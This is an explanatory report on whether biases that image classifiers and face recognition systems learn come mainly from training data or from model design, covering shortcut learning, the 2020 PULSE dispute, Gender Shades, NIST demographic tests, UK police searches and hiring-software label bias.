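# Biases that vision systems learn from training data, and whether changing the data removes them

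## What the question is and how it came to be argued

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several categories, such as cow or camel, or pneumonia or healthy lung. Almost all classifiers in use today are neural networks, which learn their rules from large collections of example pictures. The method works very well, but a typical failure is to learn a rule that fits the examples and has little to do with the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected cases from across the field, including cow detectors that depended on grass and a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. When the examples include few people from some group, or when skin colour happens to correlate with the label, the resulting errors affect some groups of people more than others.

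Some researchers hold that the training pictures are the main cause of these biases and the right thing to change. Others answer that the design of the network and its training also contributes, and is sometimes easier to change. The disagreement became a public quarrel in June 2020, over a blurred photograph of Barack Obama. The question still matters for newer models. On the benchmark in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which covers 124 misleading patterns, even state-of-the-art vision-language models (models trained on images paired with text) often relied on the wrong cue.

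### How a classifier learns, and how it learns the wrong thing

Training starts with pictures that people have labelled. The network is a very long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the structure of that formula, meaning the layers, their sizes and how they connect. Given a picture, the network returns a probability for each category.

An objective, also called a loss, turns the network's mistakes into a single number that training tries to make small. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the loss on that picture is −log p: about 0.11 when p is 0.9, and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Over n pictures x with labels y, training minimises the average:

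L = (1/n) × Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The computer takes a small batch of pictures, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with the next batch, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. At the end, engineers test the network on pictures they held back, normally a random share of the same collection.

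Suppose the collection holds 1,000 pictures of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 95% of the pictures right without using the animal at all. A patch of green is also much easier to detect than the outline of a cow from any angle, so weights that respond to grass reduce the loss fastest. Under cross-entropy, each picture's gradient at the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once the network has learned the rule, p is close to 1 for 95% of the pictures, so they drive little further learning. Geirhos and colleagues also note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. The 100 exceptions still produce large gradients, so a real network will often learn to use some mixture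 of grass and cow, or will memorise the exceptions.

Testing on held-back pictures does not expose the problem, because the cows in them stand on grass too. Exposing it requires pictures of cows in other places. The best-known illustration comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which ran three cow photographs through ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third photograph, also by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are enough to show that the failure happens, but too few to show how often.

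The link between cows and grass in the collection is a spurious correlation. Grass becomes a shortcut when the network relies on it. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the task is meant to measure, and it fails when conditions change. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes the distinction for robots that follow written instructions. Let T be the instructed task and Z an irrelevant visual cue. In the training data I(T; Z) > 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. That inequality describes only the data. To find out whether the trained robot's behaviour depends on Z, researchers can train it on task A with cue A and task B with cue B, then test it on task A with cue B. Testing an image classifier on cows on sand and camels on grass applies the same method.

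Researchers can either remove the correlation from the data or leave it there and try to stop the model from relying on it. Most of the dispute is about which of these works, and with what drawbacks.

The failure has several names in the literature, as the title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) suggests. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture.

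### Rare groups, misleading cues and bad labels

"Biased data" covers at least three different faults, and a cure for one can be useless against another.

Sampling bias occurs when some groups or conditions are too rare in the training data. *Deep social neuroscience*, a review of neural networks as tools for studying the social brain, describes a classifier trained on equal numbers of happy and sad faces, most of them belonging to White people. Race has no connection with the label, so the network can't use it as a shortcut. It would still probably do worse on Black faces because it has seen few of them. The natural remedy is to add more pictures of the rare group.

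A spurious correlation can remain even when the categories are balanced. The imaginary collection above already contains as many camels as cows, and collecting ten times as many pictures in the same proportions would not remove the correlation. The collection lacks pictures of cows on sand, and somebody has to notice that before going out to take them.

Label bias means that the labels record a prejudiced or mistaken judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, describes the usual way this happens, in which a screening tool is trained on an employer's earlier decisions and can learn to disfavour women because the employer did. Adding examples from the same employer only teaches the model the prejudice more accurately. Testing on held-back examples does not reveal the prejudice, because they carry the same labels, and a model that copied it perfectly would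 score 100%. The remedy is to use a different label, such as a measure of how people performed once hired, though that may have biases of its own.

### How researchers measure the failure

Average accuracy hides most of this, so the standard alternative is worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the test pictures into groups, each a combination of a label and an attribute, compute the accuracy in every group and report the lowest. On the imaginary collection, the pure grass rule scores 100% for cows on grass and camels on sand, and 0% for cows on sand and camels on grass. Its average is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Using this measure requires extra work, because someone must label the attribute as well as the category. It can also be imprecise, because the worst group is often small. With 50 pictures and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the figure by about six percentage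 points either way.

Face recognition needs other measures, because it compares pictures instead of sorting them. The system takes two photographs, computes a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is how often it matches images of two different people, and the false non-match rate is how often it fails to match two images of the same person. Patrick Grother, who runs the tests of such systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told Route Fifty (*How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, 2018) that no single percentage can state a system's accuracy, because there are two kinds of error. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so testers usually fix one and report the other. Grother's slides, for example, chart the false non-match rate at a threshold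 that produces one false match in a million comparisons.

The two errors also hurt people differently. A false non-match may lock someone out of their own phone. NIST warns that a false positive in a police search of a mugshot database could lead to a false accusation.

### The argument over PULSE

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) presented PULSE as a way to turn a tiny, blurred face into a sharp one, so it generates images rather than classifying them. Shrinking a photograph destroys detail, so many different sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels, and the original can't be identified from those pixels alone. PULSE therefore generates a plausible face. It uses StyleGAN, an existing generator of artificial faces trained on photographs from the website Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers z into a face G(z), and PULSE adjusts z until the face, once shrunk, matches the blurred input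 to within a small tolerance.

On 20 June 2020 a Twitter user fed a pixelated picture of Obama into a public demonstration of the system, which produced a picture of a white man. VentureBeat described other outputs that showed Muhammad Ali as a white man and Samuel L. Jackson with blond hair. When another academic cited the Obama picture as a sign of the dangers of bias in AI, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." LeCun said that PULSE made everyone look white because the Flickr collection contains mainly white people, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African.

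Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, had shown with Joy Buolamwini that commercial face analysis was less accurate for darker-skinned women. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes Gebru's reply to LeCun: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She also pointed him to a tutorial that she and Remi Denton gave at a computer vision conference that month, in which they argued that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

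LeCun then wrote a thread of 17 tweets. The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), by Andrey Kurenkov, preserves part of it. In the thread, LeCun denied that his first tweet had made any such reduction, since he had not written that systems are biased *only* when data is biased. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective, and how people deploy the system. In other tweets he ranked them. He wrote that features had been a primary cause of bias when engineers designed them by hand, but that modern networks learn their features from raw pixels, "which leaves us with data as the primary source." He added that choosing one generic architecture over another would not make a system intrinsically biased towards people of certain types.

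Experiments can test that last claim, and a toy example in Geirhos and colleagues bears on it. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network was fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from the whole picture, and it learned to classify by location rather than shape. The design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors everywhere in the picture, would have prevented that shortcut. Architecture can therefore determine which shortcut a network takes even when the data are the same. However, location in a picture is very different from skin colour, and LeCun had explicitly set aside such general learning preferences, or inductive biases, as a different subject.

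LeCun also wrote in the tweet that the most efficient remedy was to equalise the frequencies of the categories during training, which would force the network to attend to the relevant features of each. Researchers have since tested this on faces. As stated, the remedy suits sampling bias. It helps against a spurious correlation only if "categories" means the combinations of label and attribute, and it does nothing about bad labels.

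Yoav Goldberg, who works on language processing, replied that systems amplify whatever bias the data contain. The cow example shows how this can happen. A cow appears in 95% of the images with grass, but a classifier that must give one answer based only on the grass will answer "cow" for 100% of them. Goldberg added that a completely unbiased dataset is practically impossible. Maxim Raginsky called LeCun's ranking a bold assertion that needed proof, because what a network learns depends on the data, architecture, objective and training algorithm together.

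El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued in a tweet that the choice of loss matters. He wrote that if a system is trained on the whole American population with a squared-error loss, almost everyone will look white, whereas with an absolute-error loss, more people might look Black. He was right that the loss matters. Menon and colleagues prove that a system trained to minimise squared error should output the pixel-by-pixel average of all the faces that fit the input, whereas absolute error leads to the median. But his example seems to have the effects of the two losses reversed. If 70 of 100 fitting faces have a cheek pixel of brightness 200 and the other 30 have one of 100, the average is 170 and the median is 200, so absolute error erases the minority entirely. PULSE outputs neither the average nor the median, since Menon and colleagues designed it to avoid averaging.

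Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper and tested several explanations for the bias in PULSE. They widened and narrowed the region that PULSE searches and restarted the search from many random points, but neither change seemed to have an effect. They also checked whether the search failed more often for some groups, using 100 faces from each. It succeeded for 79.2% of Black faces and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic ones, but white faces had the second-lowest rate, 83.4%, so failed searches do not look like the main cause. That left StyleGAN as a possible cause, and they cite an analysis by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black.

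This partly favours LeCun, because it places the fault in StyleGAN rather than in PULSE's search, but it does not show that the training data are wholly responsible. Generators like StyleGAN can leave out part of the range of pictures they trained on, and Menon and colleagues say that this may have made the imbalance worse. Testing this would require comparing StyleGAN's output with the make-up of its training photographs, or retraining the system on Senegalese data, as LeCun imagined, and they report neither. There is also contrary evidence from the artist Mario Klingemann, who told The Verge, for *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't) …* (2020), that a different search through the same StyleGAN had produced increasingly non-white faces from the same pixelated photo of Obama. His method may have reached faces that PULSE's constraints exclude. If so, the data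 made white faces the most likely result, and PULSE's algorithm then ruled out nearly all others.

The argument grew heated largely because LeCun and Gebru were answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why one model produced one kind of output, while Gebru was objecting to the idea that fixing such outputs would deal with the harm. LeCun left Twitter on 28 June, asking people to stop attacking Gebru and the other critics. *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision* (Gebru and Denton, 2024) later set out Gebru's position at length. It argues that many harms of computer vision, including surveillance, have no purely technical fix in either the data or the model, and that researchers should keep open the option of not building certain systems. Experiments on training sets could not refute this position.

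### Hooker's case for changing the model

*Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) is the fullest statement of the technical side of the dispute. Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, argued against the belief that a model merely reflects its data.

Resampling or reweighting a training set to remove bias requires knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the trouble and having complete labels for those features and all their proxies. Hooker thinks that large image collections rarely meet either condition. Datasets define race inconsistently, people find requests for such information intrusive, and a model can often reconstruct a missing attribute from features that correlate with it. If the data will never be fully clean, the remaining harm depends on how the model's design interacts with the data.

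Hooker then points out that everyone in the field accepts that architecture, loss and training settings affect accuracy on the test set, so it would be odd if they did not also affect how accuracy varies across groups. The article cites work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much a model can reveal about any one training example. These techniques reduce accuracy more on darker-skinned faces than on lighter ones. Hooker's own experiments on pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller, showed a similar pattern. The length of training also matters because networks learn rare features late, so stopping early reduces accuracy most for groups that are rare in the training data.

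Hooker concludes from this that changing the model's design is often more feasible than collecting comprehensive labels. Hooker also makes a moral argument that calling bias a data problem lets the people who design models treat it as somebody else's job.

The examples are good evidence that design can worsen bias but weaker evidence that it can correct it, since in each of them the imbalance starts in the data and the design choice enlarges it. Hooker also attributes the bias a model learns to the over- and under-representation of groups. LeCun could accept nearly all of this and still call data the primary source. The two differ mainly over what to do, and there the claim about cost rests on argument rather than measurement. A team that changes its model still needs group labels on its test pictures to know whether the change helped. Hooker offers a partial answer, which is to compare a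 compressed network with the original and have people inspect the pictures on which the two disagree. This requires no labels in advance.

### Where data ends and the model begins

When LeCun proposed equalising frequencies, Alex Rubinsteyn answered that this too was "an algorithmic choice", and that data and algorithm do not separate easily. Augmentation, in which the training code automatically crops, blurs or recolours pictures during training, supports his objection. It changes the data without anyone collecting a new photograph.

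In sorting the studies below, this report counts as data whatever determines which labelled pictures reach the network, how often, and in what order. Augmentation is data because a recoloured picture of a cow is a different training picture. The order of training is also data, even when the set of pictures stays the same. So is reweighting, although it looks like a change to the loss because it multiplies each picture's contribution by some number. Giving a picture a weight of two has the same effect on the average loss as including it twice.

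Replacing the training objective changes the task the network learns, so any comparison needs to list it separately from changes to the data or the architecture. Pruning, the learning rate and the length of training belong with the model, as in Hooker's classification.

Bias from pretraining is hard to assign to either the data or the model. Many teams start from a network that someone else trained, and LeCun acknowledged in his thread that they inherit its biases along with its abilities. The Duke team used StyleGAN as a component of their model, but its bias toward white faces may have come from the data its developers used to train it. In this report, pretraining images count as data, whoever chose them.

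### What "removed" can mean

A claim that an intervention removed a bias can mean that error rates are now equal across groups. NIST looks for differences between groups in how well an algorithm matches faces, which Security Magazine's *NIST Study Says Facial Recognition Can be Biased* (2019) calls demographic differentials. Equal error rates can be easy to achieve. An operator can equalise the false match rates without changing the network by setting a separate threshold for each group, but the false non-match rates will then be unequal. Making the system less accurate for the group it served best can also equalise error rates.

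Another meaning is that the model no longer relies on the feature, so its answer stays the same when only the background or the skin tone changes. This is the strictest sense for shortcuts, but it does not guarantee equal error rates. The expression classifier trained mostly on White faces may not use skin colour as a cue for happiness and still misread Black faces more often.

Finally, it can mean that the system performs well under new conditions, such as another hospital or another camera. Buyers probably care most about this. But good performance shows that a shortcut is gone only if the shortcut would fail under the new conditions. A cow detector that relies on grass will still work well in another country if the cows there also stand on grass.

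## Audits of deployed face analysis and face recognition

Companies that sell face software seldom publish their training data, but outsiders can audit the software by submitting photographs with known answers and counting the errors for each group of people. The auditor receives the same output as a customer, which is a label or a similarity score and sometimes a measure of confidence. Because auditors can vary only the test photographs, and cannot inspect the training data or weights or retrain the model, an audit gives good evidence of how error rates differ between groups but much weaker evidence of why.

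People often confuse face recognition, which scores how similar two photographs are, with face classification, which sorts a single photograph into categories such as male and female. A recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers meant to capture identity, and a second step compares two such lists. Verification compares one photograph with one other, as when a phone checks its owner's face, while a search compares one photograph with everyone in a database. The usual measure of false alarms in a search is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate.

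The distinction between face analysis and face recognition matters because the best-known audit tested only classifiers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that people widely cite such results as evidence against face recognition, which works differently and needs its own tests.

### Gender Shades and its re-audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the audit behind Gebru's side of the PULSE argument, began by examining test sets that the field already used. In one of them, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the people were lighter-skinned and 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A classifier could misclassify all 22 women and still score above 95%.

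They built a replacement from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose populations were towards the lighter or darker end of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software misclassified.

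| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The Face++ row shows that dark skin alone did not cause the errors, since that classifier did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. A classifier that tended to answer "male" for darker faces would produce this pattern, because it would classify more of the men correctly but mistake more of the women for men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may correlate with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rarer in the training data.

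The audit also tested whether poor photographs might have caused the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. South Africa's portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included both lighter and darker people. On those 437 faces, Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on men or lighter women but misclassified 23.8% of darker women. The perfect score for lighter women means little because there were only about 27 of them, but the score for darker men is more informative because there were about 190. Differences in image quality between countries therefore can't account for most of the gap. The audit couldn't investigate the cause further because none of the three companies disclosed what training data it had used.

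Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM in 66 days and the other two in about six months. The difference in error rates between the worst and best groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

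The new software got the same photographs right, so the earlier errors cannot be explained by dark skin leaving too little information in a photograph. It is less clear whether better data produced the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data when they announced their updates, which fits LeCun's view. But neither disclosed exactly what was in the new training sets, or what else had changed in the algorithm or the training method. A new release may change several of these at once, so the before-and-after figures fit Hooker's view equally well.

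Amazon and Kairos are only a rough comparison group, because nobody had measured them in 2017, but their high error rates suggest that the whole industry had not improved on its own. The companies that were measured in 2017 might also have tuned their products to this test. Buolamwini and Raji had not released the portraits, but the first paper described the collection well enough for a company to rebuild it. IBM ran its own replication and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The re-audit found an error rate of 16.97%.

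### NIST's tests of face recognition

NIST's 2019 study tested face recognition on a far larger scale. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms, submitted as finished software by 99 developers, on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The mugshots included a record of race. For the other photographs, the researchers had only country of birth, so they used it as a proxy for race and chose 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

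False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. One algorithm, using the same threshold for everyone, had a false match rate of 0.000046 for Polish faces and 0.0024 for Vietnamese faces, about fifty times as high. Women had two to five times the false match rate of men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

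Which group fares worst depends on the type of error. In the mugshots, Black people had raised false match rates but the lowest false non-match rates of any group. In the lower-quality border photographs, false non-match rates were highest for people from Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues relate this contrast to image quality, because police take mugshots with a standardised setup designed to photograph people of all races well. Better cameras and lighting can therefore reduce some disparities, but the large differences in false matches appear even in good photographs.

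The study also found a fault in how testers had usually estimated false match rates. The testers had compared random pairs of strangers, most of whom differ in age, sex or origin and are easy to tell apart. When the researchers compared different people of the same sex, age group and country, the false match rate rose more than tenfold in every country. Tests with random pairs therefore understate the risk from an impostor who picks the passport of someone who looks similar.

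A number of algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces, which reverses the usual pattern. This finding bears most directly on training data, because Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a proxy for the people in its training pictures. They note that researchers had seen the same effect in 2011.

This comparison between Chinese and other developers' algorithms is the closest the audit literature comes to a natural experiment. The Chinese algorithms did well on the same photographs under the same procedure, so East Asian faces cannot be inherently harder to tell apart. The obvious explanation is that the Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces, although NIST did not see anyone's training set. They may also have chosen their architectures and settings by checking performance on such faces. It is hard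 to imagine an architecture favouring East Asian faces unless such faces had guided its design. The finding therefore supports the data explanation for differences by race and national origin. It is weaker evidence about sex, because the higher error rate for women appeared in most algorithms and datasets. Data could again be responsible, since many face collections contain fewer women than men, but no group of developers produced algorithms without that difference for comparison.

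Some search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC, had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. NEC's was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. The researchers point out that a search program, unlike a verification program, can use its database of other faces to correct its scores. A developer could therefore reduce the disparity without changing the training data. According to NIST's press release, reproduced by Price (2019) in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

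Industry groups object that the risk of error can be tiny even when the ratio between groups is large. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, which is ten times the rate for white men but still only one in a thousand. The objection is fair for unlocking a phone but weaker for searches, which make many comparisons. At those rates and the same threshold, searching for a white man among 10,000 other white men would return about one wrong candidate, while searching for a Black woman among 10,000 other Black women would return about ten.

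NIST has continued the tests, and its web page *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table dates from March 2025, describes the current method for verification. Testers set each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. They then measure the false match rate separately for five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and report the ratio of the highest to the lowest along with several other measures of spread. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading algorithms had changed but the disparities remained.

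The page gives a little more detail about causes than the 2019 study. It attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, and explains that the rates differ when an algorithm's scores for one group are shifted relative to another's. According to NIST, this can happen because the training images under-represent a group. A network trained on few faces from a group may learn few of the details that distinguish them, and so represent different people too similarly.

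### How one threshold produces unequal false matches

A small shift in similarity scores can produce a very large ratio. In a hypothetical example that compares only photographs of different people, group A's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Group B's curve has the same shape but an average of 1, and most scores in the two groups still overlap.

With one threshold for everybody, only the far right-hand tail of each curve produces false matches, and the tail thins out very quickly:

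| Threshold | False match rate, group A | False match rate, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 3.09 | 0.10% | 1.8% | 18 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group but increases the ratio between the groups' false match rates. Ratios from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar thresholds. The choice of measure is also a problem. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research concluding that no single fairness metric reliably assesses demographic bias in these systems.

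In the same example, giving group B a separate threshold to reduce its false matches would increase its false non-matches. Its threshold would have to rise from 3.72 to 4.72 to bring its false match rate down to 0.01%. Suppose that two pictures of the same person score 7 on average in both groups, again with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 3.72, the system fails to recognise about 0.05% of genuine pairs in either group. With a threshold of 4.72, it fails to recognise 1.1% of genuine pairs in group B, over twenty times as many.

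Grother and colleagues write that the vast majority of systems in practice use one fixed threshold. They criticise academic studies that set the same false match rate for every group and then compare only false non-matches, because this gives each group its own threshold and hides the larger disparity, which is in false matches.

### Police searches in Britain

British police use searches of this kind after a crime. They compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, and the results came out in December 2025. Quinn reports that at a lower setting, the false positive identification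 rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that wrongly produce a candidate, was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the number of false positives was particularly high for Black women.

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* identifies the software as a 2020 release from Cognitec, which had since updated it several times. The result therefore applies to the version the police were using and gives little evidence about the software they could have bought.

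An earlier NPL test, published in 2023, had more reassuring results for live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy summarises the result for the Metropolitan Police as showing that false positives at a threshold setting of 0.6 or above were very rare and did not vary significantly by race, age or gender. This result is compatible with the later one because the tests covered different tasks at different settings. The lack of a significant difference is also weak reassurance when errors are rare. A fivefold difference could easily be due to chance if one group had one false alarm and an equally large group had five.

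The setting affects the police as well as the people in the database. Extra candidates give investigators more leads, but other people bear the harm when those candidates are wrong. Wilding and Boffey report that police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

The Home Office responded that it had bought a new, independently tested algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and planned to test it early in 2026. It had also asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use the technology, according to its statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner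 called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Replacing the whole product may well solve the practical problem, but it won't show whether the old software's training data or its design caused the bias, since both change together.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A face recognition search using a poor-quality still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving-licence photograph as a possible match. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped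 the case. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit and agreed not to arrest people based on face recognition results alone.

The software's mistake led to an arrest only because several people then made mistakes too. The investigators treated a lead as an identification. The search had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness who knew only the video was likely to choose him too, and the investigators' line-up was therefore not an independent check.

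A single case can't show that race caused the software's error, since such searches also return the wrong white people. Grother and colleagues explain that investigators often run searches with no similarity threshold. The program then returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even if the person is not in the database. The false positive identification rate for these searches is therefore 100% for every group, and whether a wrong candidate is accepted as a match depends on the person who reviews the list. The researchers cite evidence that people often do this badly, and that their performance depends on their own race and sex and on those of the faces they judge.

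### Face comparison as evidence in court

Courts increasingly receive the output of face recognition as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 should mean that the observed similarity score is 1,000 times more probable if the two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Laboratories use example pairs of pictures to learn how to convert scores into ratios, a step called calibration. If the examples mix groups of people whose scores differ, the ratios will overstate the evidence against some suspects and understate it against others.

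In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts tested one commercial system used in forensic practice and seven open-source systems for demographic bias in November 2026. One test used 65,351 adult faces from FairFace, a public collection in which annotators assigned each face to one of seven racial categories. The test compared faces only with others of the same race and sex, at a threshold that gave an average of one false match per thousand comparisons. With the commercial system, Indian faces had a false match rate 2.5 times the median, white faces had a rate 0.3 times the median, and the highest rate was 8.7 times the lowest. For the open-source systems, the ratio of highest to lowest was between 2.8 and 3.6.

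These figures are imprecise because FairFace does not record who is in each picture. The test removed pairs of pictures that were suspiciously alike and assumed that the remaining pairs showed different people. With a slightly looser rule for removing pairs, the commercial system's ratio rose from 8.7 to 15.7. Results from one commercial product also cannot support any conclusion about commercial software in general.

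White faces also had by far the fewest false matches in two other collections with known identities. In one, a single calibration for everybody overstated the evidence for Indian faces by a factor of about 2.4 relative to the average across groups, and understated it for white faces by a factor of about 3.5. In the other, which had better pictures, the differences in likelihood ratio were about a third as large.

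Geradts also generated 4,991 artificial people to show the same faces in passport photographs and simulated security footage. Results differed greatly between groups in the footage but hardly at all in the passport photographs. This seems to contradict NIST, which found large differences in good-quality pictures. The discrepancy may arise because Geradts removed artificial people who looked too much like one another. With one image generator, this eliminated 70% of the West African candidates but only 26% of the Northern European ones. Such lookalikes are the pairs most likely to cause false matches in clear photographs. NIST's result is the better guide to passports because it comes from real people.

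The open systems ranked the groups in much the same order, even though they included both convolutional networks and newer transformers, and their makers had trained them on several different collections. The newest, a transformer, was the most accurate on still pictures but had the largest differences in likelihood ratio on video. So a better architecture did not make the results fairer, although accuracy and equity had improved together among the best search algorithms in 2019. The cause is presumably something the systems share. It could be training pictures drawn from the web, but most of the systems also used closely related training objectives, and the study did not vary either factor separately.

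One partial remedy adjusts the scores without changing the training data or the network. The software compares each photograph with 600 other faces of mixed origin, then subtracts the average of those scores from the score for the pair being compared and divides by their standard deviation. In the threshold example, this would move group B's curve back towards group A's without anyone recording each person's group. On FairFace pictures degraded to the quality of security footage, it reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest groups from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.8. A variant that used only the 100 most similar faces did slightly better. On real surveillance pictures, however, that variant gave 4–7% of pairs of different people a likelihood ratio above 1, which would count as evidence against an innocent person.

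### Why audits rarely identify the cause

A shift in a group's score distribution looks the same from outside the system, whatever caused it. The cause could be too few training faces from that group, an objective that neglects rare faces, or a network too small to learn the details that distinguish those faces. Grother and colleagues state that they trained no algorithms and did not try to explain their results. Their list of possible remedies is accordingly broad and includes more diverse training data, refined training, higher thresholds, and the addition of iris scans.

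Companies could resolve some of the uncertainty by publishing the composition of their training sets, as Buolamwini and Gebru asked in 2018, and recording what else changed between versions. Without those records, researchers have to train networks themselves and change one thing at a time. They can balance the faces in the training set, or keep the faces fixed and search for a fairer architecture.

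## Case reports from hiring systems

Face recognition has a right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. But nobody knows at the time of an interview how well an applicant would do the job, so the makers of hiring software have to pick something else for the model to predict. Some use the employer's earlier hiring decisions, and others use managers' ratings of people already in the job. Makers of automated video interviews often use scores that human observers gave to recordings.

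In an automated video interview, the candidate records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. According to *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, the software first turns the recording into data about the candidate's words, tone of voice and facial expressions. A model then uses these data to predict the chosen outcome.

These targets all depend on somebody's judgement, so they can all suffer from label bias. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) cites a mock-interview experiment by Muralidhar and colleagues, in which the automated assessment often rated men substantially higher than women on traits such as enthusiasm and competence. The researchers suspected that the people who gave the original scores had stereotyped the women. That is plausible, but a real difference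 in how those particular men and women behaved would produce the same scores.

Observers' scores have some value as a training target. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, from a society of workplace psychologists, reports some evidence of validity for models trained on observers' descriptions of personality. But a score can reflect both real information about a person and the observer's prejudice, and training gives the model no way to separate them.

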